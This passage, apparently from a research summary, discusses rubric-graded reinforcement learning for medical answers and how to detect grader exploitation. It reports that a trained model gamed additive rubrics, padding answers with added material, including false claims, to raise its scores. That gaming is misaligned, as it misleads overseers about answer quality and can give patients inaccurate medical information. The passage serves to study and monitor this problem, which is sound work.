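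A stronger grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics' criteria could only add points, so the model could gain points by adding material and lost none for adding a false claim. Rubrics with penalties might do better.

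All the judges in this study were language models, so it doesn't show which version physicians would have preferred. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the three judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but that comparison has the limits described above. Zhang and colleagues report that using RubricsTree as a reward improved small models' HealthBench scores by up to 67% in relative terms, but that doesn't settle the question either, because HealthBench also marks answers against rubrics.

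Developers can watch for problems during training without asking the judges at every step. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model absorbs the rubric. With the weaker grader, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the three judges' scores peaked. The grader's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so developers couldn't have spotted the problem from them. Developers can't use the gap to detect anything the rubric omits, though.

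To check the grader after training, physicians have to read the trained model's answers. They could compare each one with the original model's answer to the same question, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which. At four minutes per pair, 150 comparisons would take 10 hours and show how often physicians prefer the trained model's answer, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the grader's scores have risen sharply but physicians prefer the trained model's answer only half the time, the developer should stop trusting the grader.
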